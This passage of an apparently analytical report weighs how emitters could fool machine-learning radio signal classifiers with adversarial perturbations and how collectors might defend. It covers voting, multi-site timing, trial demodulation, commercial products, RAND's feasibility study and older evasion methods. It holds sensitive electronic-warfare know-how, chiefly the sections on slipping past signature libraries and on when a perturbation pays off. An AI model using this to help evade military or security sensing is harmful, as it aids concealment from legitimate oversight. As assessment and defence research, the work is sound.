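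The 10% rejection rate in the countermeasures study is a problem for the same reason. A collector that classified 100,000 mostly clean signals would have to resolve thousands of unnecessary rejections. That may be acceptable if software can resolve them, but not if each one needs an analyst.

### Checks that radio makes possible

A collector has more information about a signal than the samples in one classifier window, and an emitter may find it hard to make all that information consistent with a false label. Researchers have tested parts of this idea in simulation, but mostly as limits on attacks rather than as working defences.

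The simplest check is to classify the same transmission several times, starting at slightly different moments. Flowers and colleagues found that starting half a symbol late weakened a perturbation considerably, so different windows may give different labels. A majority vote helps only if each window is usually right. With five independent windows, the majority is right 84% of the time if each window is right 70% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller. An attacker who expects voting can design a perturbation for many starting points, and none of these studies measured how much extra power that would take against a voting collector.

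In Zhang and colleagues' timing tests, a one-sample error between perturbation and signal weakened some attacks a lot. This defence can't cause that error, because the signal and perturbation move together when the collector moves its window. The result applies to a second transmitter that gets its timing wrong.

Receivers at several sites also help most against perturbations sent from a second transmitter. Kim and colleagues' simulation showed that such an attacker has to know the channel to every receiver it wants to fool. When an emitter perturbs its own signal, every site receives the signal and perturbation in the same proportion, so only the noise, echoes and timing differ between sites. Combining the recordings to reduce noise could even help the emitter, because noise sometimes masks the perturbation.

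With two or more sites, the collector could also look for the second transmitter directly. If the signal and perturbation come from different places, the delay between arrival at one site and arrival at another will usually be different for each. If the difference in path length between the sites is 1 kilometre greater for one than for the other, the delays differ by 3.3 microseconds, or about three samples at a million samples a second. This is a proposal, and finding a perturbation 20 dB below the signal would require a long recording.

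Conventional measurements are more useful against an emitter that perturbs its own signal. If the intended receiver is ordinary, a standard demodulator must still be able to read the message, and the collector can use that demodulator too. It could try each likely modulation and see which gives tight groups of symbols. Some signals would fit more than one modulation, since BPSK points can also fit a larger grid. If the collector knows the error-correcting code, it can check whether the demodulated bits obey the code's rules. This works even for encrypted messages if the emitter encrypts before adding the code.

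The emitter can't easily adapt to trial demodulation without making its own link worse, so this check is more promising than hand-designed statistics alone, which Hameed and colleagues also attacked successfully. But the studies of adversarial perturbations discussed here don't test it as a defence. It would also fail against Wang and Wang's disguise, because the signal then really is 16-QAM, and against an emitter whose receiver uses a secret format.

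Checking a signal's location and traffic patterns has also been proposed, but this report has no adversarial test of either defense. A perturbation that an emitter adds to its own signal comes from the same antenna, so it shouldn't change the bearing much. If the classifier's label matches a licensed broadcast service but the signal comes from a moving vehicle, the label is doubtful. The length and timing of transmissions can be just as revealing. A signal labeled as a broadcast station that lasts half a second and then stops for a reply is more like a two-way radio.

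To defeat such checks, an emitter would have to change where it operates or how it communicates, which is harder than adding a perturbation. But legitimate users move and change their habits too, so these checks also raise false alarms. A collector would need to measure how often this happens on its own traffic before letting a mismatch overrule the classifier.

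## Does any of this work outside the laboratory?

There is no confirmed public case of an emitter using a computed perturbation to fool a signals intelligence system in the field. The clearest official statement is from DARPA, the US military's research agency, on the web page for *SABER*, its programme to find weaknesses in battlefield AI. DARPA writes that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks remain largely unknown. The statement covers military AI in general, and DARPA may not know about every attack or be free to discuss those it knows about.

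SABER may not reveal much about radio. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), its test systems are a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. An operator whose disguise works wants to keep using it, and a collector that has been fooled may never find out, or has reason to keep quiet if it does. If only one such attack in 20 would become public, someone who saw a 50% chance that an attack had happened should lower that to about 49% after hearing of none.

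Governments also keep much of the research secret. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) commissioned a study of machine learning for radio signal classification. Dstl published the contract but withheld even the expected secrecy level of the literature review, under the defence exemption in the freedom of information law.

### Official programmes

Military interest in these attacks is public, although most results are not. In Navy SBIR's *Defeating Cognitive Sensors* (2019), the US Navy asked small companies for ways to exploit weaknesses in an adversary's neural-network sensors and to protect its own. It especially wanted ways to corrupt sensors that keep training on incoming signals. The Navy listed electronic warfare and radar as possible applications and warned that the second phase might become classified.

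The work that has become public is about jammers. The Navy SBIR/STTR Transition Program's *Defeating Cognitive Sensors* describes software from the company Vadum that protects a radar against a jammer that learns. The software infers the jammer's behaviour from pulse descriptor words, suggests a countermeasure and checks how the jammer responds. The program's *Identifying and Characterizing Cognitive Sensor Systems in Tactical Environments* describes a second Vadum project, which models the jammer's decision logic to exploit it. The contracts ran until September 2023 and June 2024. Both methods depend on a jammer that reacts, so neither would transfer easily to a passive collector.

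Other programmes have developed the classifiers themselves. DARPA's *RFMLS*, now complete, covered learned fingerprinting and the search for important signals in a wide band. DARPA listed signals intelligence among the fields that could benefit. One part of the programme aimed to teach a radio to change its waveform so that its fingerprint became easier to recognise. DARPA presented this as a security measure, but a radio could presumably also learn to make its fingerprint harder to recognise.

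IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has a programme to detect signals that are altered, mimicked or designed to avoid interception. The programme aims to find leaks of secure data rather than to collect foreign intelligence, but a collector could use the same kind of detector against a disguised emitter.

### Systems on the market

Several companies sell learned signal classifiers but publish little that would help anyone judge how easily they can be fooled. The American company DeepSig released version 4.0 of its OmniSIG software in July 2026 and claims that a new transformer model improves accuracy and speed, but gives no figures (DeepSig, 2026). For an earlier version built on convolutional networks, DeepSig claimed speeds up to 100 times those of traditional classifiers, and up to 500 MHz of spectrum per graphics processor (*OmniSIG Datasheet*, 2024).

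Because the network has changed, an attacker's surrogate built to resemble the 2024 version would now be the wrong type. Transformers were also the hardest targets in the radar transfer tests by Xing and colleagues.

The labels in the 2024 datasheet also differ from those in most of the research. They are mostly services, such as GSM, 5G, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and broadcast FM, plus "unknown". Most published attacks try to make one modulation look like another. But a Wi-Fi signal can use BPSK, QPSK or several forms of QAM, depending on conditions, so an attack that changes the apparent modulation might leave this kind of label unchanged. Only a few studies have attacked protocol classifiers, which are closer to what such a product does.

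DroneShield, an Australian company, sells sensors that find drones by listening for their radio links. ASDNews' *DroneShield Launches SentryCiv* (2025) reports the company's claim that its RfAI software could identify over 150 drone models. Unmanned Airspace's *Droneshield releases third generation RfAI focusing on wideband detection* reported that the third generation, RfAI-3, came out on 28 July 2026. In *RfAI-3*, DroneShield claims coverage up to 7.2 GHz and "no exploitable gap" for adversaries, but it gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or test against a deliberately deceptive signal, so the claim of "no exploitable gap" is best read as advertising.

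The Finnish company Bittium is turning radios that soldiers already carry into sensors. Bittium (2026) says a software upgrade lets the radios scan the spectrum while communicating, flag unknown signals and estimate their direction, with all the AI processing done on the radio. In Shephard Media's *Bittium deploys AI to turn combat radios into EW sensors*, Bittium's product director says this complements specialist electronic-warfare equipment rather than replacing it.

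For radar, the classifier an attacker wants to fool may not exist yet. *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, from the American research institute SwRI, describes traditional methods as relying on pulse descriptor words. Methods that learn directly from the waveform are far less developed and are highly sensitive to changes in hardware and environment.

### Getting past the library as well as the model

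Many products combine a learned model with a library of known signals. In Military + Aerospace Electronics' *Why drone detection is becoming a spectrum intelligence problem*, Bill Ostrowski of MyDefence says the library gives precision against known threats and AI covers uncatalogued signals.

RfAI-3 detects emissions and compares each with signatures it has seen before, according to Military + Aerospace Electronics' *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize*. If a signature matches, the software classifies the emitter from the stored information. If none does, it creates a new signature and shows the signal to the operator with a confidence assessment. It can then use that signature to recognise the emitter next time.

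An attacker who targets only the learned model could fail whether or not the signal still matches a library of known drones. Suppose a drone's control link carries a perturbation that would make a neural network label it as Wi-Fi. If the link keeps its usual packet timing and synchronisation pattern, it may still match an entry in the library. If the perturbation spoils the match, the system may report an unknown signal, which could attract more attention than the correct label would have. To pass as Wi-Fi, the link has to mislead the model without matching a known drone.

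How much protection this gives depends on details that manufacturers don't publish. If the software also uses a neural network to compare signatures, one perturbation might affect both the comparison and the model. Manufacturers also don't explain which result the software uses when the library and the model give different answers. If a home-built transmitter isn't in the library, the software has to rely on the model alone.

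### RAND's test of feasibility

The most direct public study of whether such attacks are practical is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022 by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. In its scenario, one side searches for a valuable military asset with cameras, imaging radar and signals intelligence, while the other tries to hide it. AI processes the data because people can review only a small part of it, and analysts confirm any detections.

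The first test used small photographs and FGSM to measure how much an attacker needs to know. The classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything, and to 18% when the attacker had different training data and guessed the wrong network design. Secrecy therefore didn't help the defender much in this test, although the attacker could edit every pixel directly.

Physical attacks were much harder than digital ones. Patches around a Jeep reduced detection to nearly zero when edited into images, but printed patches stopped working when a drone filmed from higher than roughly 100 feet. For imaging radar, metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a standard detection score from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images of vehicles with reflectors brought the score back to 56%.

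For its signals intelligence case, RAND tested software that identifies speakers from intercepted voice recordings. The case didn't include modulation, hardware fingerprints, encrypted messages or radar signals. The speaker had to remain understandable to a human listener, much as an emitter's signal has to remain readable to its intended receiver.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified (%) |
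|---|---:|
| None | 82 |
| Lower volume | 75 |
| Computed adversarial change | 70 |
| Added static | 56 |
| Lower sampling rate | 32 |

Crude changes worked better than the computed one, which supports RAND's argument that simpler methods are often better. But the comparison was unfair to the computed attack, because its inventors designed it to fool speech-to-text software and RAND tested it on speaker identification. RAND also sent recordings over a cheap software radio and found that the received audio was too noisy for automatic transcription. Unaltered recordings were also too noisy, so the test shows that the radio link was poor, not that the attack failed.

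Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Their main reasons were that attackers need too much knowledge, often have no practical way to deliver the attack, and have cheaper methods available. They expected combined sensors to reduce the risk further.

Delivering the perturbation is least of a problem in radio, because the emitter's own signal already reaches the collector. Flowers and colleagues found that the channel still weakens the perturbation, but Liu, Xu and colleagues have built radio hardware that attacks learned wireless systems despite the channel and poor synchronisation. Attackers still need knowledge of the target, and easier methods are still available to them.

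RAND's argument about repeated observations applies only partly to radio classifiers. Even if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of video frames, the detector would find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, assuming independent errors. A radio classifier that takes 128 samples at a million samples a second makes about 7,800 decisions a second, so the same success rate would leave about 78 correct labels a second. A single detection can be enough to reveal a vehicle, but those 78 labels would be mixed with more than 7,700 wrong ones. The errors would probably be correlated, since the emitter might use the same pattern throughout.

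Combining sensors creates its own problems. RAND examined a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car's software changed its classification of a pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time. A collector that started a new track whenever a signal's label changed would have a similar weakness, because an emitter could break up its own track just by making its label keep changing.

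### Older ways to avoid identification

Emitters had ways to avoid identification long before neural networks, and most of these don't require knowing anything about the collector's classifier.

| Method | What it denies the collector | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Radio silence, or a cable instead of radio | Any signal to record | No radio link, or a range limited by the cable |
| Low power | Detection at long range | Shorter range or a lower data rate |
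| Directional antenna | A strong signal outside the beam | The emitter has to know where its receiver is |
| Spread spectrum | A clear peak above the noise | More bandwidth, and a receiver that knows the pattern |
| Reserved wartime mode | Earlier recordings to learn from | Surprise lasts only until the collector has recorded it |
| Changed frequency or protocol | A match in the library | Both ends of the link have to change |
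| Decoys | A reliable count of emitters | Extra transmitters, which give the collector more examples |
| Computed perturbation | The correct label for a detected signal | Bit errors or extra power, and a good surrogate |

Avoiding detection, where possible, is better than being misclassified. Some drones now receive commands through an optical fibre, which leaves no radio control link to classify. DroneShield points out that the fibre limits their range and that most drones still use radio.

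In open space, reducing transmitted power by 6 dB halves the distance at which a given collector can detect the signal. A directional antenna also shortens this distance for a collector outside its beam, and some military radios now use one automatically. Mönch's *Bittium TAC WIN Smart Link 360 delivers revolutionary performance to tactical communications* (2025) describes such a system for mobile networks, although Bittium promotes it mainly for resisting jamming and improving performance.

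Spread spectrum hides the signal by distributing its power across a wide band of frequencies. If an emitter spreads a 10 kHz signal evenly over 10 MHz, the power at any one frequency falls by a factor of 1,000, or 30 dB. A receiver that has the spreading pattern can recombine the power. Frequency hopping, in which the emitter jumps between channels, is a related method. DroneShield says it makes signatures harder to match.

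A perturbation can make an emitter easier to detect with these methods. In open space, the 4 dB of extra power that the simulated BPSK link needed would let a collector detect the emitter from about 60% farther away.

Reserved wartime modes exploit the collector's need for examples. A military avoids using certain frequencies, pulse patterns or waveforms in peacetime, so no foreign library contains them when a war starts. A radar that can change its waveform from pulse to pulse, like those described in Military + Aerospace Electronics' *Vadum to refine AI and machine learning algorithms*, has many more patterns to hold back. In both cases, the classifier has few examples to learn from in advance, and the emitter doesn't need to calculate a gradient.

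New designs create the same problem even without special secrecy. According to DroneShield, Ukraine's Defence Ministry approved 413 new uncrewed aircraft systems in the first half of 2026, more than two a day. Some may not use new radio signals, but a collector still has to keep updating its library and training data.

Decoys give the collector more signals instead of fewer. RAND didn't test decoys but noted that checking false detections could occupy analysts. Decoys could also help the collector by supplying examples for retraining.

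### When would a perturbation be worth using?

Most older methods leave the collector with no signal or an unfamiliar one. A perturbation could instead cause the collector's software to give the signal a familiar but wrong label. This could be valuable where software handles nearly all the signals. Suppose a network of sensors records 10,000 transmissions an hour and one analyst needs a minute to check each. The analyst can check 60 an hour, or 0.6%, and would probably start with the unknown ones. The analyst might never check a signal that the software had labelled as ordinary Wi-Fi.

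Automated collection by ordinary soldiers' radios could make this more common. Bittium wants its sensing software to be simple enough for a conscript with six months' service to use, and such a conscript couldn't be expected to check IQ samples. The equipment for an attack is also cheap, and an operator who already has a software radio can add a perturbation by changing the software.

Getting a classifier to assign a specific, harmless label is the hardest kind of attack, and in DelVecchio's tests it usually took a perturbation about as strong as the signal. An emitter that can change its waveform would do better to send real Wi-Fi, which any good classifier would label as Wi-Fi and which would let the emitter hide among other Wi-Fi users. Its location or fingerprint might still reveal it, but they might also reveal an emitter that uses a perturbation.

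The advantage may also be short-lived. Epiq Solutions, which makes radios that run OmniSIG, claims that an operator can retrain the model and have it ready for the sensor, typically in less than a day. But retraining can start only after somebody notices the wrong labels, so a convincing disguise may last much longer than one that produces strange results.

A computed perturbation is most useful to an emitter that has to transmit, can't avoid detection and can't change its waveform because existing receivers have to decode it. The perturbation is also more useful if any wrong label is enough, or if the disguise only has to work for a few minutes. An emitter with more freedom usually has a simpler option. Operators with old radios are the most likely to lack that freedom, but they may also be unable to add a perturbation without replacing the transmitter.
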